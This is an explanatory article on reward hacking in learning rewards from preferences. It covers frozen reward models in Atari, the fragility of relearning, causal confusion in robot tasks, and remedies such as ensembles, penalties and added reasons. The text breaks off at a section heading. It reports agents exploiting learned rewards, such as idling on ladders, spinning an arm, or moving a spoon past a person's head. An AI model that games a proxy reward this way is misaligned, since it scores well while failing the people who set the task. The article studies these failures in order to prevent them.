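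Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder differently. In their account, the learned reward goes to states from which people expect reward later, so it treats a means (reaching the top of the ladder) as an end. They use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do.

Suppose an agent starts in a state that it leaves with a probability of only 1% per step. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and reaches a goal with a reward of 100, which sends it back to the start. The average reward for this loop is about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full loop earns only about 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in the intermediate state forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

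This happens when the agent cannot return often to the state with the large reward but can stay as long as it likes in a state that normally comes before it. Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions, because the agent normally can't take the same key twice and can stand on the ladder for as long as it likes. Marklund and colleagues oversimplify the game when they say that it ends once the agent completes the level with the key. The first key opens a door and play continues, with the expert's demonstrations averaging 33,220 points. In Pong and Breakout, by contrast, the events that score keep recurring in ordinary play. This difference may partly explain why the frozen models did more damage in the games with rare rewards, although the 2018 experiment wasn't designed to test that.

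This account is hard to apply to the 2018 results. The formal argument assumes that people choose a clip partly for what they expect to happen after it ends, but the oracle counts only points inside the clip. The automatic labels might have had a similar effect to human expectations, though. They always rank a clip of the expert above a clip of the early agent, even if neither contains any points, so they can attach reward to the places an expert passes through on the way to scoring. In Private Eye, preference feedback did serious damage except in the runs with automatic labels, so the frozen model there probably came from one of those runs.

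Timing errors and expected reward could both have contributed, and in the ladder example either would lead to the same behaviour. Marklund and colleagues treat the missed jumps in Private Eye as a separate problem, in which the learned reward gives some value to almost catching the suspect. Ibarz and colleagues do not report a direct test of the timing explanation, which would involve adding labels for clips that end just before a scoring event and checking whether the loops disappear.

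### One reward model per game

The 2018 paper gives the frozen-model experiment one paragraph and one figure. The experiment used a single reward model for each game, taken from the best run, so all agents trained on it shared its flaws. Choosing the best run should have favoured the frozen models, which makes the three large drops more convincing, but it also means the experiment can't show how often a typical reward model would fail. The comparison with a few online runs could easily have missed a moderate loss in the six other games. The paper plots learned and true reward together only for the three games with large drops, with one run for each, so readers can't check whether the two also drifted apart in other games without a large effect on the score.

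The experiment also replaced the policy with a new one that explored from scratch when it stopped the updates. Ibarz and colleagues did not continue training the original policy on its own frozen reward model, so their results don't show whether that policy would eventually have found the same loopholes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) calls this and similar early tests preliminary, and its own experiments focus on training new agents on old reward models.

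Ibarz and colleagues write that "we only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen". They also saw temporary cases during online training, especially when the labels contained mistakes, in which the score dropped while the learned reward rose. They credit online labels with ending these episodes, since a labeler can mark the new behaviour as worse once it appears in the clips.

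The claim also depends on what counts as hacking. With human labels and regular updates, some agents got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour because the labelers had rewarded what looked like promising exploration. The paper attributes this to labelers trying to shape the reward, and does not count it as an exploited loophole. Ibarz and colleagues conclude only that online feedback is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari.

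## Why can a reward model that served one policy mislead another?

The policy in training produces the clips that its reward model learns from. Early clips show random movement, and later ones mostly show the behavior the policy has settled into, plus any variation from exploration. The 2017 Atari runs also fitted the reward model to only the latest labels, so data on early play gradually dropped out of its training set.

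The first policy suffers little from these gaps because the reward model keeps receiving labels on its latest behaviour. A new policy trained on the frozen model gets no such correction. It begins with random behaviour, for which the finished model may predict rewards poorly. The model may then fail to guide it towards good play, or may assign a high reward to something the first policy never tried.

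Relearning means training a new policy from scratch on a frozen reward model, which tests the reward model separately from the policy that produced its data. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test has learned a policy and used the reward function only as a training aid. That is enough for a developer who needs one working policy in the original environment, but not for one who later wants to train with a better algorithm or a different network on the same reward.

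### More training, worse reward models

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, 40 pairs in each of 50 rounds. Its choices were random in exactly the way the method's Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The researchers varied only how long the first policy trained between rounds. Its total budget ranged from 1 million steps (about 20,000 per round) to 8 million (about 160,000 per round), while the number of labels stayed the same. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times, froze the resulting reward models and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs per budget.

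With a larger budget, the first policy earned a higher true return, but the new policies earned a lower one. Someone who judged the reward models only by the first policy's return would have picked the ones that were worst at training new policies.

The researchers hypothesize that the mix of clips is the cause. They plotted the true reward of clips from two training runs, one with the smallest budget (1 million steps) and one with the largest (8 million). The clips from the shorter run ranged from poor to good running, while those from the longer run were concentrated at the high-reward end. A policy that trains for 160,000 steps between rounds soon runs well, so most of the remaining labels compare two clips of good running. The reward model may overfit to those distinctions and learn too little about the transition from bad running to good, which every new policy has to make.

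This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not rebalance the clips and repeat the test. The published curves also plot only true return, so they don't show whether the new policies had found a false source of reward, which would be exploitation, or had merely received too little guidance to learn to run.

The effect also failed to appear in a much smaller task, a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward for reaching the lower right one. New policies did slightly better there than the first ones, and more training did not hurt them. The reward model did get worse by one measure, its EPIC distance from the true reward, which began to rise after about 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that so small a grid leaves little room for gradual damage, because the first policy either finds the best route in every round or explores too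 little for reward learning to work at all.

### The room nobody visited

In a second grid task, a false reward arises where there are no labels. The "stay inside" environment is a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a two-cell gap. The agent earns true reward for staying in the inside room, and rewards range from −1 to +10. Because the first policy learns to stay inside, few clips show the outside room.

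McKinney and colleagues computed a near-optimal new policy directly for each frozen reward model instead of training one by trial and error, which rules out weak exploration as the cause of a bad result. Across 20 random seeds, some of the new policies computed from a single reward network did much better than the first policy, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. When the reward model averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first. The first policy performed about the same with either version of the reward model, so its performance did not reveal the problem.

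Much of this comes from the networks' input, which has a separate entry for each cell of the grid, set to 1 when the agent is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Training never adjusts the weights attached to a cell that appears in no clip, so the reward for that cell depends largely on those weights' random initial values. McKinney and colleagues call the resulting false peaks "reward delusions". One such peak is enough to ruin a new policy if its reward is higher than any in the inside room, because the best plan under that reward model is to go to that cell and stay.

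Some made-up numbers illustrate why averaging helps. Suppose 200 outside cells have no labels, each network gives them random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best inside cell has a learned reward of 2. The highest of the 200 random rewards is typically about 2.7, so with a single network the new policy usually goes outside. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which lowers the typical highest reward to about 1.2, and the new policy stays inside.

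The protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. In this grid they do, because each network's rewards for unvisited cells come from its own random weights. Image-processing networks trained on overlapping clips may share a mistake, which averaging would not remove. The HalfCheetah reward models were single networks, so those runs do not show whether an ensemble would have helped.

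### Why a small average error is not enough

The same problem can be stated as a general bound. Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that looks best under the learned reward instead of the policy that really is best. Let J be a policy's average true reward per step and Ĵ its average learned reward. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned one. Then

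$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The inequality holds because π̂ has at least as much learned reward as π\*. The first bracket is how much the reward model undervalues the best policy, π\*, and the second is how much it overvalues π̂.

Training the reward model reduces neither bracket directly. At best, it reduces the average error over the labelled data. The error that matters for a policy is the average over the states that this policy visits, which can exceed the average over the data by a factor as large as

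$$\max_s \frac{\text{share of the policy's time spent in } s}{\text{share of the labelled data in } s}$$

Suppose one state makes up a thousandth of the labelled data, and the model overvalues it by 10 but values every other state correctly. The average error is only 0.01, which looks excellent. But a policy that stays in this state encounters it 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, so the model overvalues that policy by 10 per step. If the state is really worth 0, the policy earns nothing, even if the best policy would earn 1 per step. The first policy may spend only a thousandth of its time in that state, so the error would hardly affect it.

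If every state appears in the data, a small enough average error limits the regret. In this example, the average error must be below 0.001 to rule out the model rating the worthless state above the best policy. If a state is missing from the data, the factor is infinite and even a perfect fit gives no guarantee. More labels of the same behaviour reduce the average error without changing the factor. The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved for the EPIC distance needs broad coverage for the same reason.

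The bound describes the worst case. A real policy may never reach the overvalued state, though longer training gives it more chances to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests relearning, prompted by the results of McKinney and colleagues. Its method, PBRR, uses feedback to correct an existing reward function. New policies trained on the corrected functions from different random seeds were near-optimal in all three test environments (traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic). In glucose monitoring, though, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward.

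They advise training the new policy for the same number of steps. This is sensible when the learning algorithm stays the same, but a faster algorithm could reach the same loopholes within that limit. One of the main reasons to keep a reward model is to train with a better algorithm.

### Frozen reward models that worked

Some frozen reward models have trained good policies without new labels. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from a few ranked recordings of mostly poor play, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they saved copies of a policy as it learned from the true score, used them to record 12 episodes of varying quality, and ranked the episodes by score. A program cut thousands of pairs of excerpts from these episodes and marked the excerpt from the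 higher-ranked episode as better. They trained the reward model on these pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, then used it to train a new policy from scratch.

| Game | Best of the 12 episodes | New policy on the T-REX reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
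| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The new policy beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. The scores come from the best of three training runs per game, so they show what a policy could achieve with these reward models, but not how reliably.

The data differed from those of the failed frozen models in two ways that probably helped. The 12 episodes ranged from clumsy play to much better play, so the reward model had labels for the behaviour a new policy starts with and for the improvements that come next. The labels also reflected whole episodes, so an excerpt from a better episode counted as better even if it contained no points, whereas the synthetic oracle of 2018 counted only the points within 25 steps. The program never paired an excerpt from the better episode with a later one from the worse episode. Brown and colleagues say this rule encourages a reward that rises as the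 game progresses.

T-REX was also tested on HalfCheetah, with recordings from the first 64,000 steps of a policy's training, compared with the 1 to 8 million steps that McKinney and colleagues used. From the worst nine recordings, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, the new policy learned to cover 46.9. From the worst 24, with a best distance of 89.9, it reached 143.4. These results fit the idea that labels on early, bad behaviour are useful to a new policy, but they don't confirm it, because T-REX also averaged five reward networks and added a penalty for effort to the learned reward. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX failed when given better recordings. The best one covered 54.6, and the new policy covered 7.3.

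The Atari results also conflict less with the 2018 experiment than they seem to. The frozen models of Ibarz and colleagues caused a large drop in three games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. T-REX scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when Brown and colleagues tried it with recordings of novice human players. They did not test Private Eye. In the other six games that both papers cover, the frozen models had caused no large drop. The kind of game may therefore matter as much as the data.

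Even the successes include odd behaviour. In Pong, the T-REX reward favoured long games that ended without a clear win or loss, much like the endless volleys of 2017. In Qbert, the learned reward poorly predicted the scores of good play, yet the policy found a repeatable trick that none of the recordings showed, luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points. The trick also happened to raise the true score.

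### Can uncertainty expose an exploit?

A designer without access to the true reward needs another way to tell a good new policy from one that exploits the reward model. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring how much a policy's predicted return varies across reward functions consistent with the same rankings. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to compress the screen into 64 numbers, then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. A random search collects 200,000 sets of weights, favouring those that explain the rankings well. The researchers play a policy 100 times, compute its return under every set of weights, and take the average and the 5th percentile. A low 5th percentile means that a small but plausible share of the reward functions rate the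 policy badly.

They tried this on policies saved at several stages of ordinary training and on a "no-op" policy, which never acts and scores no points but can survive for a very long time in some games. The table compares the no-op policy with the last saved policy and, for Breakout, with a policy trained on the single most probable reward function.

| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | Game score |
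|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | last saved | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | no-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | last saved | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | no-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | last saved | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | no-op | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider the method worked as intended. The no-op policy had the highest average because it collected about 0.001 per step for almost 100,000 steps, while the last saved policy collected about 0.02 per step for 3,000 steps. But the no-op policy's 5th percentile was very low, which revealed the problem. The rankings were also consistent with a slightly negative reward per step, which adds up to a huge loss over so long a game.

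In Breakout, the approach gave the worst 5th percentile to the policy that played best. That policy scored 401 and the best recording scored 32, so it was breaking rows of bricks that no recording had reached, and nothing in the rankings ruled out that this was bad. High uncertainty marks a policy as unfamiliar, so it can't distinguish an exploit from play that is better than anything in the data.

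In Seaquest the method failed to detect the exploit. Even the 5th percentile was far higher for doing nothing than for real play, because almost all the sampled reward functions made the same mistake. In both games a little labelling solved the problem. Ranking one run of each of the two unfamiliar Breakout policies raised the 5th percentile to 289 for the good one and lowered it to −13.5 for the no-op policy. In Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step stretch of inaction, ranked last, lowered the no-op policy's 5th percentile to −578.

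The researchers also tried two ways to estimate uncertainty that take less computation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, often failed to flag the no-op policy. In Seaquest, it predicted a return of 16,211 for that policy and 280 for the last saved policy. An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave the no-op policy the lowest average in all five games. But in Breakout it also rated a policy that scored 389 far below one that scored 2, and a new policy trained on the ensemble's reward in Seaquest scored zero. So averaging five networks does not always work, even though it removed every failure in the two-room grid.

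The researchers wrote the no-op policy by hand, but they also tested an exploit that training had produced. An earlier version of Bayesian REX had taught a Beam Rider policy to move left and right between two lines of enemy fire, which kept it alive without scoring. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with those of two others. Bayesian REX correctly ranked the exploit policy last (predicted return 28.8, true score 2). But it ranked the policy trained on its own learned reward (predicted return 68.1, true score 649) above a policy trained on the true reward (predicted return 36.7, true score 2,135). Ranking the policies by 5th percentile gave the same wrong order.

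## Why does high accuracy on held-out comparisons not ensure the right reward?

A designer without a true reward to check against can still hold out some labelled pairs of clips and measure how often the reward model gives the higher total reward to the clip the labeler chose. But the held-out pairs show the same kind of behaviour as the training pairs, and a policy trained on the learned reward can end up behaving quite differently.

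A learned reward can predict unseen comparisons well even though a policy that maximises it does badly by the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this problem reward misidentification and study it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

### Causes and their companions

One common source of misidentification is causal confusion, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the real cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) had already described it in networks that copy an expert. In one example, a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver, and the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road the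 light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop.

The same effect appeared in Pong when the expert's previous action was written on the screen as a number. The network that saw the number predicted the expert's held-out moves better than a network that didn't, but it played worse.

Tien and colleagues draw the causal structure of reward learning as a diagram. Some features of a situation, x, determine the true reward. The true reward and noise in the labeler's judgment, η, determine which of two trajectories the labeler prefers. Other features, z, do not affect the reward but may vary with x, because the two share a cause or because of how the researchers collected the data. The reward model receives x and z together, without any indication of which is which, and learns about the reward only from the labels. In a second version of the diagram, the true reward also depends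 on features u that are missing from the model's input.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a labeler who compares clips of a robot arm picking up boxes and always prefers the large box. In every pair the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward model that scores red boxes higher ranks every training pair correctly, along with every held-out pair from the same collection. Only a pair with a large blue box and a small red one could show whether the model had learned size or color, and the data contain none.

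### Three robots that passed the test

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories. A synthetic oracle compared every pair, which makes 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. These all follow from a single ranking of the 324 trajectories, which takes about 2,240 bits to write down, so they contain less information than 52,326 independent comparisons would.

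The conditions favored learning the right reward, since the oracle made no mistakes and the reward model's input included everything needed to work out the true reward. The test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 new trajectories. After fitting the reward model, the researchers trained a new policy on it for a million steps. They trained another policy on the true reward and scored both policies by the learned reward and the true reward, averaging over three runs.

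| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 0.100 |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 0.603 |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 0.013 |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 0.970 |

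In all three tasks in the table, the policy trained on the learned reward collected more of that reward than the successful policy did. The failures therefore came from the reward model, not from a weak learning algorithm.

More comparisons of the same kind helped in one task, Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.057 to 0.437 to 0.603 as the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. In Itch Scratching, the success rate never exceeded 0.013. In Reacher, it rose only from 0.040 to 0.100, and the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though test accuracy improved from 0.939 to 0.966. A designer choosing among the three Reacher models by test accuracy would have picked the one with the worst true reward.

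On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the reward model stopped misranking the policies once it had enough comparisons. The model trained on 780 comparisons rated the worse policy higher, as in the other tasks. With 7,140 it rated the two policies about equal, and with 52,326 it rated the good one far higher (816 against 191). The policy trained on that last model still did badly, but only because the learning algorithm failed to find behaviour the model would have rated higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward models to the task's simplicity, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs.

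### How the arm learned to spin

The true reward in Reacher is minus the distance from the arm's tip to the target, minus the squared size of the torques (the turning forces on the joints). The reward model also receives the target's coordinates and the joints' angles and angular velocities, none of which affect the true reward directly. In the training data, though, fast-moving states happened to be slightly better than average.

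To find out what the network had learned from this, the researchers computed a gradient saliency map, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, at every step of a trajectory. The map showed three errors. The model had a small positive response to angular velocity, rewarded an increase in one component of the distance to the target, and rewarded torque at one of the two joints when it should have penalised both. The policy trained on this model folds its arm and spins very fast.

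A small error in the learned reward can change which policy scores highest. For example, suppose the learned reward is −10 times the tip's distance from the target, plus an erroneous term of 0.1 times the arm's velocity. In the data, the distance ranges from 0 to 0.4 and the velocity from 0 to 5, so distance changes the reward by up to 4 and velocity by at most 0.5. The model therefore ranks most pairs correctly. But a policy that keeps the arm folded at a distance of 0.4 and spins it at a velocity of 100 earns −4 + 10 = 6 per step, while a policy that holds the tip on the target earns 0.

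The data included arms that folded without reaching the target, and the reward model correctly rated them below arms that reached it. Its high test accuracy reflects judgments like that one. The fast spin was outside the data, so test accuracy doesn't measure how well the model rates it.

In Feeding, the error involved a feature that does matter, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Let d be this position along one axis, negative when the spoon is in front of the face and positive when it has gone past the mouth. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it contains −|d|, while the learned reward rises with d. The two are identical when d is negative, and nearly all the recorded trajectories approach the mouth from the front. The learned reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth, so a policy trained on it moves the spoon behind the person's head. More comparisons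 of spoons in front of the face would not have revealed the mistake.

The Itch Scratching policy showed both kinds of error. It followed a signed distance, and it turned the last section of the arm in circles because the learned reward gave weight to the movements of two joints.

### Conditions that make it worse

Since the spinning depended on an irrelevant input, one remedy is to remove such inputs. This greatly improved the policy in Reacher, where performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in. It didn't help in Feeding, where the main error concerned the spoon's position. It also requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, which is feasible when the inputs are a list of joint angles but harder when they are pixels, as in Atari.

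Larger reward networks did not reliably improve performance either. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with all 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher with the same number, it improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to do worse.

Tien and colleagues then gave the labeler flaws from a benchmark of simulated teachers. One teacher followed the Bradley–Terry rule and sometimes chose the worse of two trajectories, mostly when they were close in quality. Another gave less weight to early steps, a third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policy performance fell sharply while test accuracy stayed high. Reward models trained on labels from the Bradley–Terry and skipping teachers had test accuracies at least as high as those trained on the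 oracle's labels, but produced much worse policies. Models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 produced worse policies than models trained on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

With unlimited comparisons, Bradley–Terry noise can reveal the sizes of rewards, but here each pair had only one label. Adding more noisy comparisons appeared to make the policy worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%.

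Hiding relevant information from the reward model did more damage than anything else in Feeding. Without any input about the food, the reward model taught a policy that brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of episodes, against 97.3% when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food itself. The information was therefore essential for judging the behaviour but not for carrying it out. (The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the table above, probably because these runs used a larger reward network.)

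Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even when the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs, enlarged the network and the data set, and kept the labels perfect. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the numbers needed to check these conditions but didn't learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added one input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. But to supply that input, a designer has to write a program that detects success, which is much of the work that learning from comparisons was supposed to avoid.

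### Close to the truth on the wrong data

Tien and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward using the EPIC distance, which is 0 for perfect agreement. They measured it for each model on the behaviour the reward model had trained on and again on behaviour from policy training. The table also gives the correlation that each distance implies.

| Reward model | Distance on its training data | Distance on the policy's data |
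|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 (correlation 0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Larger network | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Feeding, oracle labels | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Feeding, Bradley–Terry labels | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Feeding, food information hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

The larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward on its training data but had no correlation with it on the policy's data. The noisy Feeding labels show the same reversal, but the differences are small. When the food information was missing, the learned reward was far from the true reward on both sets of data, so anyone with the true reward could have detected this failure before training a policy.

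The researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the reward model's training data by training a classifier to distinguish that data from the policy's behaviour. They used the classifier's outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two, which is larger when they are easier to tell apart. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 with full information and 45.7 without the food information. It was usually larger with noisy labels than with perfect labels, but in Reacher with 52,326 comparisons it was slightly smaller.

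*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) relates this problem to selective inference, which in statistics means drawing conclusions from the same data used to choose the question. Here the same reward model is used both to select the policy's behaviour and to rate it.

A designer without access to the true reward can still inspect the reward model. Saliency maps would have shown its response to joint velocity before anyone trained the arm, although someone would have had to recognise that such a small response was dangerous. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) replaces the neural network with a decision tree that a person can follow. Policies trained on the trees often performed about as well as policies trained on neural reward models, and the trees could help people spot a misaligned reward.

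### A penalty for leaving the data

If the trouble starts when the policy leaves the data, a penalty for leaving might prevent it. Tien and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained a discriminator in advance, multiplied its estimate of the divergence by a constant (0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10), and subtracted the result from the learned reward. None of the constants helped, and performance got worse. Their explanation is that the discriminator gave the policy a second learned function to exploit.

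The discriminator stayed fixed while the policy trained, so, like a frozen reward model, it gave outputs for behaviour it had never seen. Staying close to the data was also a poor goal, because the data included completely random behaviour.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had more success with a similar penalty. They retrained the discriminator as the policy changed, and they kept the policy close to a competent base policy. They also proved how much a good fit on the base policy's behaviour can guarantee. Suppose the learned and true rewards have a correlation r there, with standard deviations σ̂ and σ. For any policy π, with π₀ as the base policy and J and Ĵ as the average true and learned reward,

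$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

χ² measures how far the behaviour of the new policy π has moved from the base policy's. Each combination of state and action has a ratio, which is the share of time π spends on it divided by the base policy's share. χ² is the average of this ratio over the time spent by π, minus 1. It is 1 for a policy that spends all its time on one half of the base policy's behaviour, and 9 for a policy that concentrates on one tenth.

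With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that raises the learned reward by one standard deviation must raise the true reward by at least 0.63 standard deviations if χ² is 1. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is −0.34, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from. Like the earlier bound on regret, this one gives no guarantee if the policy does something entirely new, such as the reacher's spin.

The experiments mostly used handwritten rewards that left something out. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the handwritten reward gave priority to saving money on insulin. The base policy had a true reward of −72,600. Training on the handwritten reward lowered this to −599,000 without a penalty for departing from the base policy and raised it to −47,600 with the penalty, while training on the true reward reached −43,400. Penalising only differences in the choice of action, as language-model developers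 do, gave −73,400, no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at each step add up to very different glucose levels. Staying close to the base policy prevented disasters, but in a pandemic simulator it also ruled out most of the possible improvement. The best penalty there raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward reached −2.7.

For policies that train only on fixed recordings, *OPRIDE* (2026) also limits the damage by reducing the discount factor wherever its estimates of future reward disagree. A false reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 10 with a factor of 0.9, so the policy has less to gain from it.

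### Comparisons that separate cause from companion

The remaining remedies are meant to correct the reward model itself. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), Tien and colleagues tried several ways of collecting the comparisons in an earlier version of their study, and all of these methods were prone to causal confusion.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the offline case, where the designer has a fixed set of recordings and can only ask for comparisons among them. They built six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Recordings of good play end with the agent at the goal and the water still, so a reward model can learn to reward still water, which an agent can achieve by stopping anywhere.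 In another task, the agent must reach a particular door, which is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during testing. The researchers limited poor play to a tenth of the recordings because people avoid collecting costly failures in practice.

The IMPEC method builds a ranking of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the ranking would give the most information about the reward network's weights. To find that place, it asks the labeler to compare the recording with ones already ranked. It then infers the remaining comparisons, since a recording that beats the third-best also beats the fourth. A full ranking of 30 recordings yields up to 435 comparisons.

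With the same number of questions to the labeler, IMPEC had a higher average return than the standard method in all six tasks. In the lava task, where the agent must cross a row of lava cells through a gap, it averaged 17.65 against 8.70. The standard method sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the false one. The evidence for the improvement is weak, because each average comes from five runs and the difference was significant at the 5% level in only one task. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, which could still be chance (p = 0.08).

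The standard method needed ten times as many comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC, but on Reacher, 67 times as many comparisons hardly raised the success rate. The difference probably comes from the recordings. A few of the grid recordings show behaviour that breaks the false pattern, so a larger sample is more likely to include them. More comparisons cannot help if none of the recordings show such behaviour.

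A labeler can also say why they prefer a clip. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people about individual features as well as whole examples, which helped most when only a few features mattered. Hwang and colleagues use a sentence such as "the cube is larger", which a frozen language model turns into a vector. Their method splits the reward model's internal representation of each clip into a part along this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training then requires the first part to explain the preference and, in the stricter version, the second part to contribute equally to both clips.

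They tested this with a robot arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube had the same colour throughout training, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often image-based reward models chose the right clip after the swap.

| Task | Trained on this task alone | Trained on four tasks, no reasons | Trained on four tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
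| Pick | 0.167 | 0.533 | 0.960 |
| Push | 0.610 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| Place | 0.460 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Pull | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.980 |

The reward model trained on Pull alone was right in every comparison before the swap and wrong in 95% of them after it. Training on several tasks at once accounted for much of the recovery, and the reasons accounted for the rest. Using several tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the preference overall. The reasons also helped in a version of the test without images, where the researchers supplied them for only a quarter of the comparisons. Accuracy on Pick was 0.783, compared with 0.540 for a model trained on that task without reasons.

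In these tests, a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always true, whereas people may give vague or wrong ones. The policies also trained offline on recorded play, which kept them from straying far from it. The colour swap changes the surroundings of familiar behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasons would help when an arm learns a new behaviour such as spinning.

Language-model researchers have found similar shortcuts, including long answers and an agreeable tone (*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, 2025). *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model write the missing comparisons, which are pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that matters. It also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them ties, so that features such as bullet points do not raise the reward by themselves.

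Writing the missing comparisons in advance requires knowing what is missing. In their last appendix, Tien and colleagues tried online updating, which doesn't need that knowledge. They started with a reward model and a policy trained on the original data. In each round, they recorded 10 trajectories of the current policy, compared them with each other and with the original trajectories, and trained both networks further. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policy was still poor.

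A shortage of new labels doesn't obviously explain this. If the original data were the largest set of 324 trajectories, each round added 3,285 comparisons, and the 50 rounds together added three times as many comparisons as the first reward model had trained on. The researchers call the trial preliminary and don't investigate the cause. The result conflicts with the Atari results of Ibarz and colleagues, who found persistent exploitation only when no new labels were added.

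## How does online updating stop exploitation, and when does it fail?

A new label stops exploitation only if several things happen in sequence, and each of them can fail.

### One repair, step by step

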